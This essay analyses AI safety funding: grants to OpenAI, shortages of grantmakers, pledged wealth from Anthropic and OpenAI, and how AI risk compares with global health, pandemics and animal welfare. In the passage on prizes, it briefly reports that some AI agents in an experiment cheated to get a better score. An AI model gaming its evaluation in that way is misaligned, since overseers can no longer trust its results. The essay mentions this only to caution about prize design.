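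The strongest defence is that someone else would have developed the method. Another comment on the post points out that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and argues that the team would have moved to language models anyway and found this method or an equally good one. This is a fairly convincing defence against the charge of harm. But if the method was coming anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it also deserve less credit for its benefits. They can claim a large benefit only if they made the method arrive sooner or work better, in which case they probably also helped to sell the product.

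### The OpenAI grant

People who worry about grants backfiring usually cite the $30 million that Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, recommended for OpenAI. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could use as it saw fit. Each year's payment nearly matched the $10.5 million that the whole safety field expected to spend in 2017.

Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for influence. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought a partner inside OpenAI could encourage alignment research and make it more respectable elsewhere. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most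 of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, but it didn't discuss whether the money would speed this up. It disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei, two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mostly getting an endorsement, since the money hardly mattered to it. After ChatGPT, critics worried more that the grant had sped up AI development. They argued that even a tiny contribution to a race between the largest technology companies could outweigh whatever good the board seat did.

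Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI already existed and had promises of up to $1 billion from its original funders. Without the grant, it would probably have looked for investors a little before 2019, when it created its for-profit company, so the grant may have delayed that step. One defender guessed that people from effective altruism who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a far larger effect than the money had. This defender thought most of those people would have worked there without the grant.

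The benefits are hard to check, because people who know what the board seat achieved reportedly can't discuss it for legal reasons. Its most visible test came in November 2023, when the board, which by then included former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Karnofsky has said that he considers the grant neither one of the foundation's better grants nor one of its worse. The grant probably did little to speed up AI, and it seems to have given Open Philanthropy less lasting influence than it hoped for.

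### Where the path is clearest

Funding better tests is the clearest way to turn money into lower risk. Chen and colleagues' agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and many existing benchmarks don't measure what people assume they do. Money can buy the staff and computing power needed to design and check a test, and other researchers can find out within months whether it works. Designing tests also does less than most technical work to make models more capable. But a test lowers risk only if someone acts on a bad result, so it is more useful when a regulator or company has committed in advance to acting on one.

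Experimental support is strongest for training methods that target failures we can already test for well, but donors may add little by funding them. Companies have commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks and made-up answers, and the experiments are now cheap. Extra money would probably achieve more if spent on failures that customers don't complain about, such as a model flattering them.

Policy work can produce binding commitments, as it did at OpenAI, but one success doesn't tell us how often such efforts fail. There is hardly any such evidence for research whose results nobody can yet check. That research may still be the most important work in the field if Bowkis and colleagues are right, but a donor who funds it has to rely on the judgement of the researchers and of whoever chose the project. The case is weakest for giving unrestricted money to a company that builds advanced AI, because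 the money directly funds capabilities and reduces risk only if the donor's influence lasts.

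## Whether the field can absorb more money

A donation can lower risk only after someone turns it into work. The money usually goes first to a grantmaker, who finds and assesses projects and recommends them to a funder. The grantmaker backs an existing organisation or a founder who wants to start one. The organisation then hires staff, who may produce something useful after some months or years.

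If any step in the funding process has too few people, money accumulates before that step. A donor with no adviser may put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for granting the money. Americans held over $326 billion in these accounts in the 2024 financial year, and in a typical year more than a third of the accounts make no grants. A foundation with too few grantmakers leaves applications waiting, and one with too few founders to back runs out of projects to fund. An organisation that wins a large grant but can't find staff leaves the money unspent, although it already counts as safety funding.

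A rough calculation suggests that workers are scarce too. Philanthropic spending in 2026, excluding money for later years, may be about $900 million. At $300,000 a person, including overheads and computing, that would pay for 3,000 people. The whole field has perhaps 1,400, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grants. Even at $600,000 a person, the money would pay for 1,500. So the field has to grow very quickly, spend much more on each worker, or leave money unspent.

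### The case for more grantmakers

Professional grantmakers mostly blame a shortage of grantmakers for limiting how much money the field can absorb. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (March 2026) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He said the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he had low confidence in it, and thought that including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to 70–90.

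Besides reading applications, a grantmaker may ask an applicant for a more ambitious budget, make the second half of a grant depend on early results, or persuade a promising person to start a new organisation. The grantmaker then has to convince the senior people who approve the money. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other things, such as advising groups he had already funded. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund, but the foundation rejected them or left them waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

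Two months later, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

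Both had reasons to make the job sound important. Muehlhauser worked for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and his post was a job advertisement. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving for Astralis, a smaller funder, and listed both organisations among the places readers might apply. Their interest is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them, because they know the work far better than outsiders do.

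The $30 million figure is plausible as an average, since dividing the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 among 50 grantmakers gives $36 million each. But an average doesn't show how much less money would be granted if one of them left, because colleagues would pick up the best of that person's grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team offers better evidence that a shortage of staff limits grantmaking. It tripled its staff while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and it thought the good done per dollar stayed about the same. We'd expect that result if too few staff had been holding back good grants, although the team was judging its own work.

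The number of grantmakers needed also depends on the size of the grants. Suppose "tens of billions" means $20 billion over five years, or $4 billion a year. If each grantmaker handled $30 million a year, it would take about 130 of them to distribute the money. At $100 million each, it would take 40, and the world may already have that many. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Resolution total about $298 million, nearly 30% of what it expected to commit in 2026. A few people can approve grants of that size, but the recipients then have to do the hiring.

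### The dispute under Muehlhauser's post

A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found the shortage hard to understand. He said five organisations could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour; MATS, which trains safety researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The fund's temporary grantmakers spend a month or two researching groups like these and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

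Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other funders to avoid depending on one. Its next project might be worthwhile but less valuable than the foundation's other options. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when the foundation lacked the capacity to investigate again. Or it might be waiting in the queue.

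Only the queue and the missed reinvestigations are evidence of too few grantmakers. If an organisation wants a second funder, or its next project falls below the foundation's standard, hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving won't close the gap. Muehlhauser gave no figures for how often each reason applies. One reader suggested an easy step, which was to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each group so that it could fill the gaps where other money would help.

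Muehlhauser also said that most of the new staff time on his team would probably go to working out strategy and creating organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications. This is a good reply to the comparison with the temporary grantmakers, who mostly respond to applications. It also narrows the claimed shortage, because a team can lack people who can create organisations and still have enough people to approve a larger budget for METR.

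Another commenter divided 1,400 safety workers by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would handle fewer than three organisations, and many of their grants are renewals. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking for herself, replied that the ratio should instead count the people who could work on safety if they had funding. The commenter wasn't convinced, since that number might include nearly everyone.

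I agree with her that the number of existing workers is the wrong measure for a funder trying to bring in new ones, but the number of potential workers isn't much use either, because nobody can count them.

A third commenter asked what grantmakers should do when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few. Unless they can create good projects, some of them might do more good by leaving to do safety work themselves. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether commissioning new organisations works, and there is little public evidence on that. Hazell's best-known example is MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019 when it was a student side project with five fellows. Each year it now runs several groups of around 100 fellows, and it reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. But students had the idea for MATS, so its success is better evidence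 for making small early grants to other people's ideas than for commissioning. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe.

The angriest comments came from job applicants. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but rejected applicants learned by email that more than 1,500 people had applied. They complained that organisations keep announcing a shortage of people and then reject nearly everyone. Muehlhauser replied that some recruits came straight from university and did well, but that the foundation had a high standard and its managers had little time to train people. A commenter answered that the foundation should hire more managers.

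A pile of 1,500 applications doesn't show that good grantmakers are easy to find. Still, if an empty post really delays $30 million by a year, a high standard is expensive. Safety funding has grown about sevenfold in two years on a comparable definition, or 2.6-fold a year. If that continued and returns were logarithmic, a dollar given next year would do a little under 40% as much good as one given now. A new grantmaker whose choices were only half as good as an expert's would then be better than waiting a year for the expert. The exception is a grantmaker who funds harmful projects, and one commenter cited the foundation's old grant to OpenAI as a reason for care. (Experienced people made that grant, so a high hiring standard may be weak protection.)

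### Pledged AI wealth

Much of the expected money comes from AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 that day, then fell to $87.64 by 23 November, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

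The table values the Anthropic shares at the $83 offer price. The employee and matching figures are a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes reports, adjusted to that price. All the amounts are for charity in general, and only an unknown part will go to AI safety.

| Source of money | Approximate value | How firm it is | When it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | The fund already has the shares | No timetable announced |
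| Shares pledged by Anthropic staff | $20B | Pledges under a company programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff gifts | $46B | Set out in the programme's terms | After the staff give |
| Pledge by Anthropic's seven founders | $112B | Not legally binding, and revocable | Some from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B | The foundation owns the shares | $25B pledged with no time frame, at least $1B of grants pledged for the year from March 2026 |

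Anthropic's founders promise to give away 80% of their shares. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, this pledge was worth about $38 billion. By late October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Forbes estimates that the seven founders' combined stake is worth $139.5 billion at the offer price (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026), and 80% of that is the $112 billion in the table. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts their stake nearer $150 billion, which would make the pledge worth $120 billion. The pledge has grown since February only because the share price rose, and the price could fall as quickly.

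Anthropic's stock-market filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The amounts, dates and recipients are undecided. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors' sense of danger could make them give faster than the holders of earlier fortunes did.

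The Public Benefit Fund is more certain to have money, because Anthropic has already transferred 846.8 million shares to it. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. But the fund may not spend much on preventing severe harm. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that the fund could help workers displaced by AI, including through direct payments, and that neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had published detailed plans as of October.

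The gifts so far mostly go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to San Francisco area charities, starting with recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. In May, the OpenAI Foundation set aside $250 million to study jobs and the economy, separate from the $250 million that Manifund guessed it would give to AI safety this year. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation board in September, which is one sign that safety may get more attention.

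If the founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year, over 60% of what all philanthropists expect to give it in 2026. It would receive none of this money if they chose to fund medicine instead.

Organisations that expand before the money arrives could run short of funds. When the FTX Future Fund appeared in 2022, people left their jobs to start safety projects. After it collapsed, many more people were competing for about the same amount of money as before. Anthropic's wealth has a firmer basis, but its share price moved by more than $30 in its first three trading days.

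### Donors who own AI companies

Some critics expect this money to favour technical research that AI companies find useful over campaigns to slow or stop AI development. That could happen even if every donor acted in good faith, because a successful campaign could leave them with less to give. A law that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would take about $11 billion off the founders' pledge and $7 billion off the Public Benefit Fund. Selling the shares early and buying others would weaken this conflict of interest, but the lockups prevent the founders from selling most of theirs for up to a year.

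Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, which creates an additional problem. An evaluator that depended on the fund would be testing the models of the company that controlled the evaluator's budget.

Existing funders have similar ties. KSL notes that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

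Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the worry. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so the company will fund campaigns for at least some regulation of its own industry. But it may fund only campaigns for regulation it already favours. A much harder test would be whether it would give a grant to people who want it to stop training new models. The same test would also be useful for judging its founders' independence.

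### A narrow circle

A donor's preferences matter more when that donor supplies over half of the money. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, has stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on digital sentience and the work of many Republican-leaning think tanks. As a private foundation, it can't pay for political campaigns, and the law severely limits its support for lobbying. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. So a field with a very rich main funder can still have good projects that lack money.

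A former leader of an AI policy advocacy group also criticised the grantmakers' backgrounds. He looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. By his count, the staff included about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, which he thought made the funders favour research too much. He had a stake in the argument because his group had needed money from donors like these. However, the funders saw a draft, and none of their corrections changed his main point.

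His remedy was a written scoring system. In the homelessness programmes he used to help run, an applicant could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. Nobody can score an alignment paper that way, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. He accepted that funders should overrule a score that seemed wrong. Still, written criteria would let applicants see when they had no chance, and junior or part-time reviewers could use them for a first assessment, which would save senior staff some time.

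### Ways to spend faster

Funders can also pay for results instead of choosing people in advance. In 1996 the XPRIZE Foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent over $100 million before one won in 2004. In an advance market commitment, the funder instead promises to subsidise purchases of a product that meets a set standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines on these terms, and by one estimate the programme had saved about 700,000 lives by 2020. For AI safety, a funder could promise to subsidise the first buyers of a reliable tool for outside audits.

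Prizes need a result that judges can check. Anyone can see whether a craft reached space, but a prize for an "aligned" model would reward whatever the test measured. Some of the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cheated for a better score, and people chasing $100 million would have far more reason to. Prizes are therefore more promising for tools that independent testers can try on cases the entrants haven't seen. Writing the rules and judging the entries would take experts' time, though probably less per dollar than ordinary grants. A prize can also go unclaimed, as Google's prize for a private moon landing did, which wouldn't help a donor who wants money spent soon.

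Another proposal is modelled on Y Combinator, an investor that gives each of the 250 to 300 start-ups in a batch a standard $500,000 after a quick review. This could work well for finding unknown founders, but it couldn't absorb the expected money by itself. At that grant size, $1 billion a year would fund 2,000 new groups annually, which is more than the number of people in the field today.

Readers of Muehlhauser's post suggested smaller changes. Foundations could use part-time outside reviewers, as many science funders do, or let newcomers start by making small grants and give larger budgets to those who choose well. Starting with small grants would test applicants on real decisions before anyone hired them, though somebody would still have to judge the results. One commenter thought AI safety funders already required less thorough grant investigations than they had a year earlier.

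Some charities can prepare for a windfall by buying equipment. KSL describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised money for a larger supply of phones costing about $15 each. AI safety, however, needs experienced managers, who take years to train. Muehlhauser said he could hire only so many early-career grantmakers before he needed more senior people to manage them. Anthropic's founders will be free to sell their remaining shares by November 2027, so funders that want more managers by then will have to promote current staff or recruit from other fields.

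## Comparing AI work with other causes

Even if the AI safety field can use another dollar well, that dollar might do more good somewhere else. Prioritising AI leaves less money for malaria nets, pandemic preparation or better conditions for farm animals, so the choice should depend on what each cause would achieve with the money. AI companies' budgets matter to this comparison only if they change the risk from AI.

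### What each cause receives

80,000 Hours charts yearly government and grant spending on several problems and describes the figures as rough orders of magnitude. For AI and pandemics, it chose upper estimates and says the true amounts could be a lot lower. The second column of the table gives only philanthropic money, using the grants expected in 2026 for AI safety.

| Cause | Government and grant money | Philanthropy alone |
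|---|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | $1 billion | $1.78 billion |
| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Climate change | $100 billion | $6–10 billion |
| Factory farming | No estimate | $400 million |

The AI figures are inconsistent, because the figure for philanthropy is larger than the total that should include it. The $1 billion figure is out of date. The other figures are rough too. If the amounts for AI and pandemics could each be three times too high or too low, pandemics might get anywhere from about as much as AI to 90 times as much. The world spent about $130 billion on disease outbreaks in 2024, but most of that wouldn't help against a new engineered virus. 80,000 Hours thinks that under $100 million goes to the measures that would help most, but nobody has narrowed the AI figure in the same way.

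Factory farming is now more neglected than AI safety, a reversal since 2024. That year, AI safety received about $246 million in grants on a comparable definition, while factory farming received $400 million. AI safety is now expected to receive more than four times as much as factory farming, if funding for factory farming has held steady. With logarithmic returns, and if the two causes were equally large and tractable, an extra dollar for AI safety would have done 1.6 times as much good as one for factory farming in 2024, but would do less than a quarter as much now.

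How far AI leads pandemics depends on which pandemic spending is counted. On Toby Ord's estimates, AI poses a little over three times as much existential risk as engineered pandemics. If the two are equally tractable and pandemics get $10 billion, an extra dollar does about 19 times as much good on AI. But a biosecurity expert who has worked with 80,000 Hours put the relevant pandemic spending at between $1 billion and $10 billion, and at $1 billion an extra dollar does less than twice as much good on AI. Pandemics may also be easier to deal with. Governments could monitor waste water, stockpile protective equipment and fit buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. 80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics as nearly tied with losing control of AI and with people using AI to concentrate power.

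### A break-even calculation

Global health is a useful benchmark because researchers have run trials that show roughly what a dollar buys. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that a $3,000 donation can save a child's life. At that price, $1 billion saves about 333,000 lives. Human extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so $1 billion of safety work saves as many lives on average if it cuts the chance of extinction by

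333,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00004

This is about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000.

The cost of saving a life is uncertain. At $5,000, the bar falls to 1 in 40,000. An extra $1 billion in donations would probably raise the cost, and so lower the bar further, because health charities fund the cheapest opportunities first. But a child saved from malaria might have 60 years left, compared with perhaps 45 for the average person alive today, so counting years instead of lives raises the bar by a third.

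Whether safety work clears the bar is guesswork. One guess is 80,000 Hours' example of 10,000 people who together cut the risk by one percentage point. If each costs $300,000 a year and works for 30 years, the total is $90 billion, and each $1 billion cuts the risk by about 0.011 points, 2.7 times the reduction needed. On Jones's baseline curve, $1 billion would achieve about 1/350 of the reduction needed. The two guesses differ by a factor of more than 900, and neither is based on measurement.

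80,000 Hours also says that each of those 10,000 people would save perhaps 20 times as many lives as someone who spent a career earning money to give to global health. This comparison leaves out the cost of employing them. Employing one person for thirty years at $300,000 a year costs $9 million, which could save 3,000 lives if a donor gave it to health charities instead. The safety worker's estimated total of 8,000 lives is still higher, but less than three times as high.

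A donor who distrusts such estimates should discount them, and so require a larger claimed cut in the chance of extinction. Giving weight to future generations reduces the cut required, because extinction would prevent them from existing. 80,000 Hours offers a deliberately simple figure of a million future generations, assuming that people survive for another 100 million years with one generation a century. The table shows how much someone would have to claim $1 billion could cut the chance of extinction before a donor should prefer that use of the money to saving 333,000 lives.

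| Who counts | No discount | 90% discount | 99% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 240 |
| One future generation of the same size as well | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 480 |
| A million future generations, each at 0.1% weight | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 240,000 |

The hardest bar in the table, about 0.42 percentage points, is 100,000 times higher than the easiest. The forecasters with strong track records in the 2022 tournament put the total chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, so by their estimate no programme could reach the hardest bar. Giving weight to future generations also favours AI work over malaria work much more than it favours AI work over work on engineered pandemics, since a bad enough pandemic could end the human future too.

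Comparing AI safety with farm animal welfare requires a separate judgement about how much animals count relative to people. Campaigners persuaded hundreds of companies in America and Europe to switch to cage-free eggs, at a cost of about $85 million over ten years. 80,000 Hours says this has spared around a billion hens from cages, or about 35,000 hens for $3,000. For a donor who would rather spare 35,000 hens than save one child, these campaigns are the right comparison for AI safety, and a harder one to beat than malaria charities. The spending and the number of hens both come from the person at Coefficient Giving who funded the campaigns. The number of hens spared per dollar is also an average, so the next campaign may spare fewer.

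### How far estimates of the risk differ

The newest large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. The table lists them alongside other group estimates of different outcomes.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
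| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | The same | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Panel of AI experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| AI specialists in a tournament | 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasters with strong track records in the same tournament | 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

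AI Impacts emailed its survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Of those whose answers counted, 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

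The 2026 panel's estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of this total risk to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. A donor's expectations about AI progress can therefore determine whether they consider AI a larger danger than all other causes combined.

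Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). LeCun thinks engineers can make AI safe. 80,000 Hours also names Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell as sceptics. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

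None of these estimates is a measured frequency. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate but says that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

### Why the same spending looks excellent or poor

Suppose that $1 billion of safety work removes one thousandth of whatever risk of extinction there is. The table keeps this assumed fraction fixed and varies only the size of the risk.

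| Chance of extinction | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800 | $1.25 million |
| 0.38% | 30,400 | $33,000 |
| 3% | 240,000 | $4,200 |
| 10% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 50% | 4 million | $250 |

If health charities can save a life for $3,000, AI work does more good per dollar only when the risk is above about 4.2%. Two donors who agree on everything a grant would achieve but disagree about the risk could therefore reach opposite conclusions, with one judging the grant more than twice as good as malaria nets and the other judging it a tenth as good.

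The comparison also depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. The 2026 panel considered one that kills at least 10% of people. If it killed exactly 10%, removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, so malaria nets would save more lives per dollar even at the panel's higher figure. Permanent disempowerment is harder still to value, because people might survive it.

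Very high estimates of the risk don't necessarily favour safety work either. Someone who thinks disaster is 99.9% likely probably thinks no affordable amount of research would prevent it, so they would expect research to remove far less than a thousandth of the risk.

A donor who can't decide whom to believe has to combine the estimates, and the result depends on the method. Giving equal weight to 0.01% and 10% produces an ordinary average of 5%, just above the 4.2% threshold. With this method, a donor needs to be confident that the risk is low, rather than just unsure, to dismiss it. A geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, gives 0.32%, well below the threshold. The ordinary average is the natural choice for someone maximising expected lives saved, but it lets the highest estimates dominate the result, even if there is little evidence for them.

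### Objections to putting AI first

Some people object that tiny probabilities shouldn't decide where money goes. A $3,000 gift to AI safety matches a malaria donation if it cuts the chance of extinction by one in eight billion, but the donor will almost certainly have saved nobody. One reply is to judge the whole programme instead of the single gift. To match malaria donations, a $1 billion programme would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 24,000. That is a little over a third of an American's yearly chance of dying in a car accident, which few people consider too small to matter for road safety. The comparison is imperfect because a good road rule saves somebody nearly every year, while an AI safety programme will probably save no one, though it might prevent extinction.

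That reply works only for people who give future generations modest weight. If a million future generations count at full weight, the required reduction in risk drops to 1 in 24 billion. A programme whose effect nobody could ever detect would then beat saving 333,000 children. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades fanaticism. Donors who reject it can count only people alive today, but then AI work is justified only if the risk is substantial and the work measurably reduces it.

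A different worry is that nobody can tell whether an action's distant effects are good or bad. This gives no reason to prefer malaria nets to AI safety work, since saving a child also changes the future in ways nobody can trace. The worry is stronger for the direct effects of safety work. If a programme has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the programme were certain to help, and the bar rises to 1 in 4,800. At 51% and 49%, the bar rises to 1 in 480. The history of training on human feedback suggests that this uncertainty is real, although it is smaller for some work, such as designing tests.

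People who think present harms have a stronger claim can point to children who will die of malaria this year. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child steps on it a century later. Most people would say that leaving the glass was still bad, which is a good reason not to ignore distant harm. But the example assumes that the child is hurt, and an AI catastrophe may never happen. If the danger is within a decade, most of its victims are alive now, so the dispute is more about certainty and fairness than about time. A donor who gives three times as much weight to saving a poor child as to saving an average person would triple the bar, to 1 in 8,000.

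AI also does harm now, and many researchers worry more about that. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. These answers are compatible with a 10% estimate of catastrophe, since people can worry most about what they think is most likely, but they show that the extinction estimates alone give a poor picture of researchers' priorities.

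Recent events have most strengthened the objection that other causes are now more neglected. If a dollar for AI safety does about a seventh as much good as it did in 2024, a cause that looked a fifth as good then would look better than AI safety now, provided its own funding hadn't grown. Higher estimates of the risk offset only part of that loss, since the median in the AI Impacts survey merely doubled between 2023 and 2024. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI risks have become less neglected, and it asks whether stranger problems now deserve the attention AI safety deserved in 2015. It suggests, among others, the welfare of farmed fish and shrimp, which far outnumber chickens and pigs.

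### Doubts about very large differences

80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* recommends acting as if some problems were about 1,000 times as pressing as others, although its own estimates of size and neglectedness imply a difference of 10,000 times. It estimates that moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty multiplies a person's impact by 10 to 100, and that moving from global poverty to existential risk multiplies it by another 10 to 100. The low end of that second range is a tenth of the hundredfold advantage over global health that logarithmic returns imply.

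One reason for caution is that extreme estimates tend to be partly error. In an influential comparison of health treatments, the best appeared about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, but researchers later checked the calculation against data and found mistakes that had inflated the top result. The equivalent figures for AI safety are harder to check, so they probably need a larger downward adjustment.

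80,000 Hours also mentions spillovers and epistemic modesty. Spillovers occur when work on one problem helps with another. Better pandemic defences, for instance, would limit the harm somebody could do with an AI-designed virus, so some pandemic spending also protects against the misuse of AI. Epistemic modesty means giving some weight to the views of informed people who disagree, and many informed people think global health or animal welfare should come first.

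80,000 Hours acknowledges that uncertainty about how fast AI will change the world makes it harder to weigh AI against factory farming. If change is slow, the risks from AI are probably lower and society has longer to adapt, but hens are kept in cages whether change is fast or slow.

These doubts are an argument for spreading people across causes. 80,000 Hours suggests that about half of its community should work on the top issues, 30% on secondary ones and 20% on 30 or more other issues, partly because people who work on a problem learn whether it deserves more attention. *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation*, a forum post, argues that people in effective altruism would choose a wider range of careers if they took the uncertainty seriously. It contrasts choosing between causes with choosing within global development, where people can compare projects using data.

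## What follows for a career or a donation

Money for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it, so career and donation decisions need separate answers. Philanthropists gave $246 million in 2024, or about $270,000 for each of the field's roughly 900 workers. They expect to give $1.78 billion in 2026, or about $1.3 million for each of perhaps 1,400 workers.

These averages allow a rough comparison between working in the field and donating to it. If progress depends equally on money and people, with logarithmic returns to both, someone who would make an average safety worker would have to donate $1.3 million a year in 2026 to add as much as by joining the field, up from $270,000 in 2024. Deducting the $300,000 cost of employing them lowers the 2026 figure to about $1 million. If half of the grants pay for later years, it falls further, to about $340,000, which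 is still more than most people can give.

### From a problem to a role

80,000 Hours advises readers to choose a problem first and a role second. Its 2026 guide claims that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact by over 100 times. The guide ranks AI risks and engineered pandemics above great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. It asks readers to adjust the list for their own values, skills, motivation and opportunities.

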